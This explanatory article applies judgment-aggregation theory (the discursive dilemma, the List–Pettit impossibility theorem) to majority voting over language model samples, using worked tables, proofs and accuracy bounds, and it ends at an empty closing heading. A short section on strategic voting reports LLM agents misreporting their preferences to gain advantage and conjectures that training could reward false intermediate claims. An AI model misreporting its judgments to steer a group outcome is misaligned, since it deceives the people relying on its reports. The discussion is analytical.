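# The discursive dilemma in language model voting: aggregating reasoning steps or final answers

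## How consistent reasoners can add up to an inconsistent group

In the discursive dilemma, a group settles several connected questions by majority vote, and the majority's answers contradict one another even though each member's answers are consistent. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with more than one judge, and philosophers and economists later built the theory of judgment aggregation on it. It can also arise when software asks a language model the same question many times and combines the responses by vote.

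### Three judges and a contract

The usual example is a lawsuit that the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made up in 1993 and that List and Pettit (2002) retell in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges vote as follows.

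| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. Judges 1 and 2 each think that one condition fails, so each votes against liability, and Judge 3 thinks that both hold. If the court counts the votes in the last column, the defendant wins by two to one. If it instead counts the votes on each condition and then applies the law to the results, it finds that there was a valid contract (two to one) and a breach (two to one), so the defendant is liable. The judges' opinions are the same in both counts. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe in *The Many as One* that in such cases the court's choice of voting protocol settles the outcome.

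The split arises because the two conditions have different majorities. Judges 1 and 3 accept the first condition, Judges 2 and 3 accept the second, and only Judge 3 accepts both. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) describes the general pattern, in which a majority supports each premise (a claim on which the conclusion depends) but only a minority accepts all the premises.

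Enough agreement on each premise rules the split out. Suppose a share s of the voters accepts each of k premises. At most a share k(1 − s) then rejects at least one premise, so at least 1 − k(1 − s) accepts them all. If that is more than half of the voters, both ways of counting favour the conclusion. This happens whenever s is greater than 1 − 1/(2k). Longer arguments therefore need more agreement to guarantee this result, with each premise needing more than 75 percent support when there are two premises and more than 95 percent when there are ten.

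With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each claim passes by two to one, so a group that votes on the claims and follows the results would give up the pay rise.

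When any one premise is enough for the conclusion, a group can reject every premise and still accept the conclusion. In Pettit's example, a workplace will introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure people that their colleagues are pulling their weight. One worker accepts only the first reason, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. The group therefore rejects each reason by two to one but approves the time clock by two to one. In the contract case, as *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes, a conclusion that passes on a direct vote also passes on a vote by premises, because everyone who accepts liability has accepted both conditions. Voting on the conclusion is therefore stricter than voting on the premises when all the conditions must hold, and more lenient when any one of them is enough.

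### The same table with samples from a model

A language model produces text a small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can yield different responses. A *sample* is one complete response, typically some reasoning followed by an answer. A *step* is an intermediate claim in that reasoning on which the answer depends.

Suppose a company asks a model whether its warranty covers a repair. Under the terms, the repair is covered if and only if the fault appeared within the warranty period and was a manufacturing defect. The customer's letters are vague about dates and how the machine broke. The company samples the model three times.

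| | Within the period? | Manufacturing defect? | Repair covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 2 | no | yes | no |
| Sample 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The samples correspond to the judges, the two steps to the premises, the final answer to the conclusion, and the warranty terms to contract law. A *final-answer vote* adopts the answer that most samples give, so the company refuses to pay. A *step vote* takes a majority on each step and derives the answer from the winning steps, so the company pays. Judgment aggregation theorists call these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures.

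*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a set of experiments on group deliberation among models, uses repeated calls to one model in place of the different individuals in human studies. These calls differ only through the randomness of text generation, whereas three judges also have separate educations and careers. This matters a good deal for whether the majority is likely to be right, but it doesn't affect the logic of the table, which depends only on the pattern of yes and no.

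### Where voting on samples came from

Voting on samples took hold with *self-consistency*, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers had usually generated a single chain by choosing the most likely continuation at each step, and one mistake could spoil the result. Self-consistency instead samples many chains at random and keeps the most common final answer. If sample i consists of reasoning rᵢ and answer aᵢ, the method returns the answer a with the largest count Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gives the answer a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning rᵢ helps produce the answer aᵢ but is not part of the vote.

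The gains were large for the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B model went from 56.5 percent correct with a single chain to 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 samples. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to samples with higher probability under the model, but the best version of this scored 74.1 percent, so there was little reason not to count every sample equally.

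Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting helps because correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different ones. The winning answer does not need more than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is right only 30 percent of the time. The correct answer still wins if no single wrong answer gets as many votes.

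Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes self-consistency as one of the most widely used ways to get more out of a trained model, but finds a weakness in its rationale. A wrong answer can win the vote if many of the errors are the same, and reasoning made matching errors more likely. Qwen3, a family of open models, can run with or without a reasoning mode on identical weights (the numbers that training fixes). In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning switched on. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509.

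The name "self-consistency" can mislead, because "consistent" here means frequent. The method does not check whether the winning answer follows from the steps that most samples accept, and in the warranty case the answer does not follow.

### The paradox and the dilemma

The *agenda* is the list of connected propositions that every voter judges. In the warranty case, it contains W (the fault appeared within the period), D (it was a manufacturing defect), C (the repair is covered) and their negations. A *judgment set* is all the verdicts that one voter, or the group, gives on the agenda. Sample 1's judgment set is {W, not D, not C}. List and Pettit require each voter's set to be complete (for each proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation), to be consistent, and to contain any agenda proposition that follows from its members.

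*Propositionwise majority* accepts every proposition on the agenda, steps and conclusion alike, that more than half of the voters accept. For voters with judgment sets A₁, …, Aₙ, the group's set is

{φ in the agenda : φ belongs to more than n/2 of the sets A₁, …, Aₙ}.

In the warranty case, this gives {W, D, not C}. That combination violates the terms of the warranty, although each sample is consistent with them.

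Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, distinguishes two problems that many writers treat as one. The *doctrinal paradox* is a conflict between two procedures, in which voting on the steps and voting on the final answer give opposite conclusions. It applies only where there is a settled division between premises and conclusion. The *discursive dilemma* is a contradiction within one set of majority verdicts, and it needs no such division.

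In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts consider three propositions about the year 2050: greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration; if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free; the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. One expert accepts all three. Another accepts the first and rejects the other two. The last accepts only the conditional. Majorities therefore accept that the gases will exceed the threshold and that this would melt the ice, but a majority denies that the ice will melt. Here the experts disagree about the inference itself, as samples from a model may also do. It is unclear which majority judgment to reject. One could keep the first two and conclude that the ice will melt, or accept the majority's denial that it will and reconsider one of the others.

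The same problem can arise with numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. Each expert multiplies correctly. The median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers, which implies a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Combining a model's intermediate figures one at a time can produce the same discrepancy.

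Mongin's distinction matters in practice for model voting. A system that counts only final answers can face the doctrinal paradox, since voting on the steps could have led to a different answer. But its answer cannot contradict the majority verdicts on the steps, because it does not adopt any. A system that prints the winning answer beside the most popular steps adopts verdicts on both, so its answer can contradict its steps.

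### From courts to committees

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Mongin points out that Condorcet already described the result as a set of inconsistent propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists two other forerunners, Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The modern work began with Kornhauser and Sager's interest in appeal courts. Many later authors date the doctrinal paradox to their 1986 article. Mongin thinks this is the wrong reference, and credits the definition to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone and the contract example to the pair's 1993 article, *The One and the Many*. In that article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither way of counting is always better, and that judges who meet the paradox should discuss it and take a "metavote"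 on which method to use.

Pettit then extended the problem beyond courts. He called it "discursive" rather than "doctrinal" because it can arise in any group that decides on the basis of reasons, even one without a shared legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two flawed options. List and Pettit put the problem into formal logic and proved that it is not peculiar to majority voting. Mongin credits them with founding the theory but thinks they lost something by treating the legal doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to vote on, when it might be better understood as a rule that binds the court from outside.

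### What the samples must supply

Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as an example of judgment aggregation. The comparison extends to samples from one model only under certain conditions, which ordinary samples often don't meet.

Voting on steps works only if the samples address the same propositions. Judges in a contract case do so because the law specifies the questions they must decide. Self-consistency, however, relies on the idea that a hard problem can be solved in several ways. One sample may solve a geometry problem with coordinates and another with similar triangles, leaving no common step to vote on. A developer can create common steps by naming them in the prompt and asking for a verdict on each, but the samples then lose some of the variety that made voting attractive.

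Software must also be able to extract the verdicts. Wang and colleagues looked for the words "The answer is", which finds the final answer but not the verdicts on the steps. Even final answers can be hard to extract. Althoubi reports that a model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until he excluded the responses that the grader could not match to any option. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when it is unclear whether two answers are equivalent, extra votes can produce a confident shared error. Steps are harder to match than answers because they are written as free text. A sample that doesn't state a verdict on every step has an incomplete judgment set, and someone has to decide how to count it.

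Finally, the voters must agree on a link from the steps to the answer, which List calls the connection rule. In the contract case, every judge accepts that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach. The "only if" matters because many steps in a model's reasoning are merely one way of reaching an answer, and a majority can reject such a step and accept the answer without contradiction. Where samples disagree about the link, as the climate experts do, the link should be put to a vote too.

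This inconsistency does not matter when a group is voting on preferences. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing a restaurant, whose votes on reasons (whether food or convenience matters more, and which place has better food) favor one place while their direct votes favor another. The pattern is formally paradoxical, but it should not concern anyone, because each friend has the final say on their own preferences. A warranty claim calls for judgments, which can be mistaken, so it is reasonable to ask whether to trust the votes on reasons or the direct votes.

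Samples can be combined in three ways. The final-answer vote follows the majority on the answer but leaves the group with no verdict on the premises, as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) stresses. The step vote gives verdicts on the premises and an answer that follows from them, but that answer will sometimes differ from the one most samples gave. A *whole-set rule* selects one complete, consistent judgment set instead of deciding each proposition separately. It might choose the set that the largest number of samples share, or the consistent set with the smallest total distance from all the samples' sets.

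## The List-Pettit impossibility theorem and what it means for model samples

None of these three methods simply votes on every proposition in the same way and reports the results. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method can do this safely if it meets three conditions that propositionwise majority meets. This includes methods that use a higher threshold than a bare majority or a different way of counting.

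### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose there are at least two voters, and the agenda contains two separate propositions P and Q, the compound proposition "P and Q", and the negation of each. An *aggregation rule* takes a *profile*, a list with one judgment set for each voter, and returns a judgment set for the group. According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always produces group judgment sets that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

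The group's set must thus meet the same three standards as each voter's. A set is deductively closed if it contains every agenda proposition that follows from its members. Consistency here only rules out accepting both a proposition and its negation, so the set {P, if P then Q, not-Q} is consistent. It becomes inconsistent only when closure adds Q.

*Universal domain* means that the rule returns a result for every profile in which each voter meets those three standards, including profiles in which the voters disagree.

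*Anonymity* means that the result stays the same if the voters trade judgment sets. It matters how many judges found a breach, but not which ones.

*Systematicity* means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the voters' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Let vᵢ(φ) equal 1 if voter i accepts φ and 0 otherwise. Systematicity requires a single function f, from lists of n ones and zeros to {0, 1}, such that for every proposition φ, the group accepts φ exactly when f(v₁(φ), …, vₙ(φ)) = 1.

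*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) splits systematicity into two parts. *Independence* requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on the members' verdicts on that proposition. A court that derives liability from its findings on contract and breach violates independence. *Neutrality* requires the same criterion for every proposition. A court that needs a two-thirds vote for liability but a simple majority for breach violates neutrality.

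Many rules besides majority voting satisfy the three conditions. A group could require unanimity or a two-thirds majority, or even adopt the minority's view. Each fails for some sets of votes. In the contract case, requiring unanimity leaves the court with no verdict on anything. Adopting the minority's view makes the court find that there was no valid contract and no breach, but that the defendant is liable.

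### The proof

The contract case is enough to prove the theorem for three voters. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach", so that "P and Q" means the defendant is liable.

| | P | Q | P and Q | not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for this profile. Systematicity requires the result for each proposition to depend only on the pattern of yes and no in that column, and anonymity makes the order of the yeses and noes irrelevant. The result therefore depends only on the number of supporters. P, Q and not-(P and Q) have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three.

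Suppose the group accepts P, Q and the negation of "P and Q". P and Q together entail "P and Q", so closure adds that proposition to the group's set and makes the set inconsistent.

Suppose instead that the group rejects all three. By completeness, it must then accept their negations: not-P, not-Q and "P and Q". But "P and Q" entails P, so by closure the group must also accept P, which contradicts not-P. The group's judgments are therefore inconsistent in both possible cases.

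The argument extends to larger groups. For an odd number of voters, we can add pairs in which one voter accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter each to P, Q and not-(P and Q), so all three continue to have equal support. With 41 voters, each has 21 supporters.

The case with an even number of voters is simpler still. Adding a fourth voter who accepts both P and Q makes "P and Q" tie with its negation at two votes each. A rule that depends only on the number of supporters must then accept both or neither. The odd case matters because, as List and Pettit point out, someone could otherwise mistake the theorem for a fact about ties.

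Ties still cause practical problems in model voting, since developers often draw an even number of samples. Wang and colleagues used 40, and Althoubi used eight. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a system for assigning billing codes to medical visits, breaks ties by taking the first prediction in a sorted list. Any such rule violates one of the theorem's conditions, either systematicity if it favors certain verdicts or anonymity if it favors certain runs.

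List (2012) notes in *Judgment aggregation* that the theorem also holds if the agenda contains "P or Q" or "if P then Q" instead of "P and Q". In the climate example, "the gases will exceed the threshold", "if they do, the ice will melt" and "the ice will not melt" have two supporters each, and the same reasoning applies.

The theorem assumes that each voter's judgments are consistent, but its result also applies to a model whose samples sometimes contradict themselves. If no rule can meet the theorem's conditions for every profile of consistent judgment sets, then no rule can meet them for a wider range of inputs that also includes inconsistent ones.

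### Why it takes three propositions

The discursive dilemma does not arise when a group votes on a single yes-or-no question. List and Pettit cite Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two options, majority voting is the only method that satisfies a short list of attractive properties. The dilemma can arise only when at least three propositions jointly constrain one another.

A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. For example, any two members of {P, Q, not-(P and Q)} can be true together, but all three cannot.

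Any two majorities of the same group share at least one voter. If majorities accepted two contradictory propositions, a shared voter would have to accept both, which consistent voters never do. Majority voting therefore gives consistent results as long as every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has at most two members. With three propositions, each pair of majorities still shares a voter, but all three need not share one, so the majorities can accept an inconsistent set. In the contract case, Judge 1 accepts both P and not-(P and Q), Judge 2 accepts both Q and not-(P and Q), and Judge 3 accepts both P and Q, but no judge accepts all three propositions.

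Suppose that in a written chain of reasoning, B follows from A alone and C follows from B alone, and no sample disputes either link. The minimally inconsistent sets are then pairs such as {A, not-B}, so propositionwise majority cannot produce a contradiction, however long the chain is. A contradiction becomes possible when a step depends on two earlier results jointly, as the warranty decision does, or when the samples disagree about a link.

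The same overlap argument shows how large a supermajority must be to guarantee consistency. Suppose the largest minimally inconsistent set has k members, and the group accepts only propositions with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Then any k accepted propositions share at least one supporter, so they cannot form a contradiction. The threshold is two thirds in the contract case. For an answer that depends on ten independent steps, the largest such set contains the ten steps and the negation of the answer, so the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

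### How far the conditions bend

Later authors have tried weakening the conditions one at a time, and List reviews the results, which are mostly discouraging. Pauly and van Hees dropped anonymity and found that only dictatorships, rules that always copy one fixed voter's judgment set, satisfy the remaining conditions. Others also dropped anonymity but replaced completeness with the weaker condition of deductive closure. This allows only rules under which a fixed subgroup decides whatever its members agree on and everything else stays open.

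Dropping neutrality also allows consistent rules. *Classification aggregation* (2026) restates the doctrinal paradox as a result about rules that decide P, Q and "P and Q" separately, respect unanimous votes and never contradict themselves. Under any such rule, the group says yes to a proposition when every member of a fixed subgroup says yes, and otherwise says no. If the subgroup is the whole group, the rule also satisfies anonymity. In the contract case, the court would then find no valid contract, no breach and no liability, which is consistent, although no judge holds all three views. The rule violates neutrality because a single vote is enough for "no" while "yes" needs all three.

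Such a rule might suit a system for which a wrong yes is far worse than a wrong no, but it works only if the agenda is simple enough. On some agendas, a chain of entailments leads from any proposition to any other, with steps that can use other agenda propositions as premises. Nehring and Puppe showed that, on these agendas, a rule that satisfies independence must be a dictatorship if it also respects unanimity and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

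A designer might also accept a rule that only rarely produces contradictory judgments. *Classification aggregation* cites approximate versions of the paradox by Nehama and by Filmus and colleagues that address this possibility. Unlike Nehama's bounds, those of Filmus and colleagues do not depend on the number of voters, so adding voters does not weaken their result.

### Numbers instead of yes and no

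A model's intermediate results are often numbers, which the original theorem does not cover. Dietrich and List extended it to variables with many possible values. Their full example of the three economists follows.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
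| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The averages, like the medians, do not satisfy the GDP equation. Average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

Dietrich and List use the word *evaluation* for an assignment of values to all the variables, and they ask for six things.

- *Universality*: the rule works for every profile of consistent evaluations.
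- *Collective rationality*: the group's evaluation respects the constraints, such as the GDP equation.
- *Anonymity*: it does not matter who submitted which evaluation.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the voters split into two camps, each united behind one evaluation, then which camp prevails does not depend on which of the two evaluations it holds.
- *Issuewise independence*: the group's value for a variable depends only on the voters' values for that variable.
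- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if a voter switches to the group's evaluation, the group's evaluation does not change.

They prove that no rule satisfies all six conditions when the problem contains a minimally inconsistent combination of values for three or more variables. The median row is such a combination, because any two of its values could be right together but all three could not.

Familiar aggregation rules violate different conditions. Taking the median of each variable violates only collective rationality. Averaging violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the voters say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and a voter who moves from 10 to 15 raises the average. Choosing the consistent evaluation with the smallest total distance from the voters' evaluations violates independence.

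The six conditions allow a different method for each variable, so the theorem still applies to a system that takes medians for quantities and a plurality vote for everything else. It also applies when the samples disagree about the equation, if the equation is treated as one more variable, as Dietrich and List suggest, with one value for "multiply" and another for "add".

They regard universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality as hard to give up. Independence seems much easier to give up, because it requires the group's view of GDP to ignore what its members think about productivity and employment, which are obviously relevant. Dietrich and List defend independence mainly by appealing to strategic voting, which does not carry over well to language models.

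### Do samples vote strategically?

Suppose the court in the contract case votes on the two conditions and derives the verdict from the results. Judge 2 thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, so the defendant should win. If Judge 2 votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable. If Judge 2 pretends to think there was no breach, that condition fails by two to one and the defendant wins. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that satisfies universality and never rewards such misreporting must also satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. A committee that distrusts its members therefore has a reason to want independence, despite the inconsistencies it can produce.

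An ordinary sample cannot do what Judge 2 did, because the model generates it from a prompt that contains neither the other samples nor the voting rule, and it has no stake in the group's verdict. A developer would have to add all of these. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) does so to test for strategic voting. It gives the model a preference ranking, the voting rule and every other voter's ballot, then checks whether the model finds a dishonest ballot that improves its outcome. The paper presents this benchmark without results for any model.

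Given such information, models do sometimes misreport to their advantage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested model agents in procedures that assign participants to places based on their stated preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which people can also manipulate, agents with full information about preferences and quotas misreported strategically. Under EADA, another manipulable procedure, misreporting often left them worse off. These agents had assigned goals, so their situation was very different from that of 40 samples answering the same warranty question. But a developer who gives each voter a role and shows it the others' votes should not assume that the voters will report honestly.

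Training might also bring back something like strategic voting. If developers rewarded a model for the voted outcome instead of the accuracy of each sample, training would favor whatever verdicts on the steps produced the rewarded outcome, even if they were false. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to score samples individually.

The main argument for independence is therefore much weaker for plain sampling, but one form of manipulation remains possible. List observes that when a group settles some propositions first and derives the others, whoever sets the order can influence the result. The law limits the choice of order for judges, whereas the developer who writes the prompt usually makes that choice for samples.

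### Are samples interchangeable?

Anonymity suits samples even better than judges. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) formalizes samples as draws from a single probability distribution, which the model and the prompt determine. Nothing distinguishes the seventh draw from the third except its content, so there is no reason to give it more say. (A group of different models is another matter, since some may be known to be better.)

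The reason for the condition is different for model samples. A dictator on a court wrongs the other judges. A system that follows only its first sample wrongs nobody, but it loses the benefit of voting, which was considerable in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

One could still weight samples by how confident the model seems in them. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing so on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat an equal vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the equal vote 98.5 percent of the time. Weights would not remove the dilemma either. If each of the three warranty samples carries less than half of the total weight, any two still outvote the third, and the verdicts stay the same. If one sample carries more than half, it decides every verdict alone.

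### Which profiles does a model produce?

List and Pettit describe universal domain as scarcely contestable, because a satisfactory procedure should not depend on luck in the votes it receives. But a developer may find propositionwise majority good enough if the model hardly ever produces profiles with inconsistent majority judgments on the questions that matter. The theorem guarantees that such profiles exist but does not establish how often they occur. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) and other work study their frequency.

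How often the majority verdicts contradict each other depends on how a model's verdicts are correlated. Suppose a sample accepts with probability 0.6 that the fault appeared within the warranty period, and with probability 0.6 that it was a manufacturing defect. The probability that it accepts both can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability is 0.36, and a few hundred samples will almost certainly yield majorities for both conditions and a majority against coverage. If the same samples accept both conditions, the probability is 0.6 and the contradiction never arises. When the model's own probabilities conflict, drawing more samples makes the contradiction more certain, because the vote shares converge to those probabilities.

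Developers can make samples more alike by lowering the temperature, which concentrates sampling on likely continuations. This increases agreement and reduces the variety of reasoning. Reasoning modes also make answers more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, Althoubi found that the smaller Qwen3 model gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. But agreement on answers is weak evidence of agreement on steps. In the warranty case, the answer in both samples 1 and 2 is no, but for opposite reasons.

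Samples can also disagree a good deal and still produce a consistent majority. List proved that propositionwise majority is consistent for an odd number of voters if they can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle voter on every proposition, and the middle voter is consistent. Warranty samples would line up this way if they differed only in leniency, with the strictest rejecting both conditions, the middle ones accepting only the dates, and the most lenient accepting both. The three actual samples do not line up, because one is strict about dates and another about defects.

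Dietrich and List give a similar condition for numerical estimates. The medians are consistent with one another if, for any two voters, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The economists' estimates don't meet this condition, since Expert 2 gives the lowest figure for productivity and the highest for employment.

### What each way out gives up

Every method of combining samples violates at least one of the theorem's conditions on some profile. The table lists the main options and what each does with the three warranty samples.

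| Way out | What it gives up | Result in the warranty case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only profiles that line up from left to right | Universal domain | No result |
| Follow one designated sample | Anonymity | Depends on the sample |
| Step vote | Systematicity, since the answer gets no vote of its own | Pay |
| Whole-set rule | Systematicity, since verdicts on one proposition affect others | A tie, if distance is the number of differing verdicts |
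| Say yes only when every sample does, and otherwise no | Systematicity, since "yes" needs more votes than "no" | Refuse, rejecting both conditions |
| Final-answer vote | Completeness, since the steps get no verdict | Refuse |
| Supermajority above two thirds | Completeness, and sometimes deductive closure | No verdict on anything |
| Majority on every proposition | Deductive closure, or consistency if one adds what follows | Both conditions hold, but refuse |

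The medical billing system uses a step vote. It runs the same classifier several times, takes a majority on each element of the doctor's decision-making, and feeds the majority results into a decision tree, which produces the code without a vote on the code itself.

The supermajority rule can violate closure as well as completeness. Suppose seven of ten samples accept that the fault appeared in time, seven accept that it was a defect, and four accept both. Each condition clears the two-thirds threshold, but coverage has only four votes and its denial has six, so neither is accepted. The company has accepted both conditions but has no view on whether the repair is covered. It could add the conclusion that follows, but it would then accept a proposition with four votes but not one with six, which violates systematicity.

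## The case for voting on final answers

Voting on final answers doesn't settle which reasoning steps are correct. But people usually ask a model a question because they want the answer, and two samples can both reach the right answer through entirely different steps.

### Different routes to the same answer

Suppose a model has to work out how many tiles cover a floor. Each of five samples divides the floor into x equal strips of y tiles and multiplies x by y.

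| | x | y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Sample 2 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Sample 3 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Sample 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Sample 5 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Most common | 3 | 4 | 24 |

The final-answer vote gives 24 by four to one. The step vote gives x = 3 and y = 4, each by three to two, and their product is 12, which only one of the five samples gives as its answer.

The step vote may be wrong here. If the floor is six tiles long and four wide, it can be cut into three strips of eight tiles or six strips of four, so Samples 2 to 5 are all correct and only Sample 1 has miscounted. The step vote combines the number of strips from one way of cutting with the strip size from the other. Without Sample 1, the vote on each step would be tied, so the only sample with a mistake decides both steps.

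The case for 24 is weaker if x and y are fixed quantities, such as the hours a machine ran and the parts it made per hour. Samples 2 and 3 then contradict Samples 4 and 5, so at least two of the four votes for 24 rest on false figures. Suppose the machine ran for 3 or 6 hours and made 4 or 8 parts an hour, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand, and each sample independently gets each figure right with probability a. The samples contain four mistakes if the true figures are 3 and 4, and five if they are 3 and 8 or 6 and 4. The relative probabilities are therefore a⁶(1 − a)⁴ for 12 and 2a⁵(1 − a)⁵ for 24, which can be true in two ways, so 12 is more probable whenever a is above two thirds. The argument from different routes therefore holds only if the samples reach the answer by different routes, rather than disagreeing about the same quantities.

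Matching mistakes can also lower voting accuracy, even when only the answers have to match. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, reprocessed a small mathematics model's responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they read only the last boxed expression in each response, instead of parsing the response with a mathematical checker, 36.5 percent of the responses had no usable answer, and voting accuracy fell from 54.9 to 37.4 percent. Voting on steps requires this kind of matching at every step.

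### Checking the answer

Some answers can be tested without looking at the reasoning. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the examples of running code against a test suite, checking a proof with a proof assistant and comparing a number with an answer key. If such a test is available while the system is running, the system has little need for a vote, since it can return any sample that passes. But Bay and Yearick think most uses have no sound test, and a wrong answer can pass a finite test suite.

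A developer who has correct answers only for past cases can still measure how often the vote is right. Li and Long (2026) did this in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, choosing among votes over one, three, five and nine samples. The chosen system had an error rate of 3.9 percent on held-out problems. Their method also gave an upper limit of 10.9 percent on the error rate at 95 percent confidence, which remains valid even though they used the same labeled problems to choose the system and compute the limit. The answers from a step vote could be scored in the same way, but a step vote also produces judgments about the steps, which an answer key doesn't cover.

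### When the most common answer wins

The statistical case for the final-answer vote is that the correct answer can win without a majority, as long as it is more likely than each wrong answer taken separately. Let p₁ be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer, and let p₂, …, p_K be the probabilities of the wrong ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that if p₁ is larger than every other pₖ, then with N independent samples

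P(the vote picks the correct answer) ≥ 1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows.

The bound follows from comparing the correct answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores 1 if it gives the rival answer k, −1 if it gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rival ties or wins only if the total is at least zero. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability of this is at most (1 − p₁ − pₖ + p₁e⁻ᵗ + pₖeᵗ)ᴺ for any t > 0. Setting eᵗ = √(p₁/pₖ) gives (1 − (√p₁ − √pₖ)²)ᴺ, which is no larger than exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²). Adding up these probabilities for all the rivals gives the bound.

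If a model is right 30 percent of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time, the bound guarantees that a vote over 100 samples is right at least 96.7 percent of the time. The bound is loose for fewer samples. With 40, it guarantees only 18 percent, although the true figure is far higher.

Conversely, Nguyen and colleagues show that if some wrong answer k is more likely than the correct one, the vote picks the correct answer with probability at most exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²), which shrinks toward zero as the number of samples N grows. Suppose the same model still gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A vote over 1,000 samples would then be right less than 0.1 percent of the time.

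A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error supports it and the correct answer needs more than half of the votes. Gui and colleagues give an example in which eight of 20 stored responses are correct and a system votes over nine drawn at random. The vote is right 97.8 percent of the time if the 12 wrong responses all differ, but only 20.5 percent of the time if they all agree. Gui and colleagues also found that, across 104 combinations of recent reasoning models and tasks, choosing the most common answer was more accurate than requiring a strict majority, by a median of 5.8 percentage points.

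The warranty question has only two possible answers, so the final-answer vote can't benefit from errors being spread across different wrong answers. Its accuracy depends on how reliable the samples are about each condition.

### How far errors scatter

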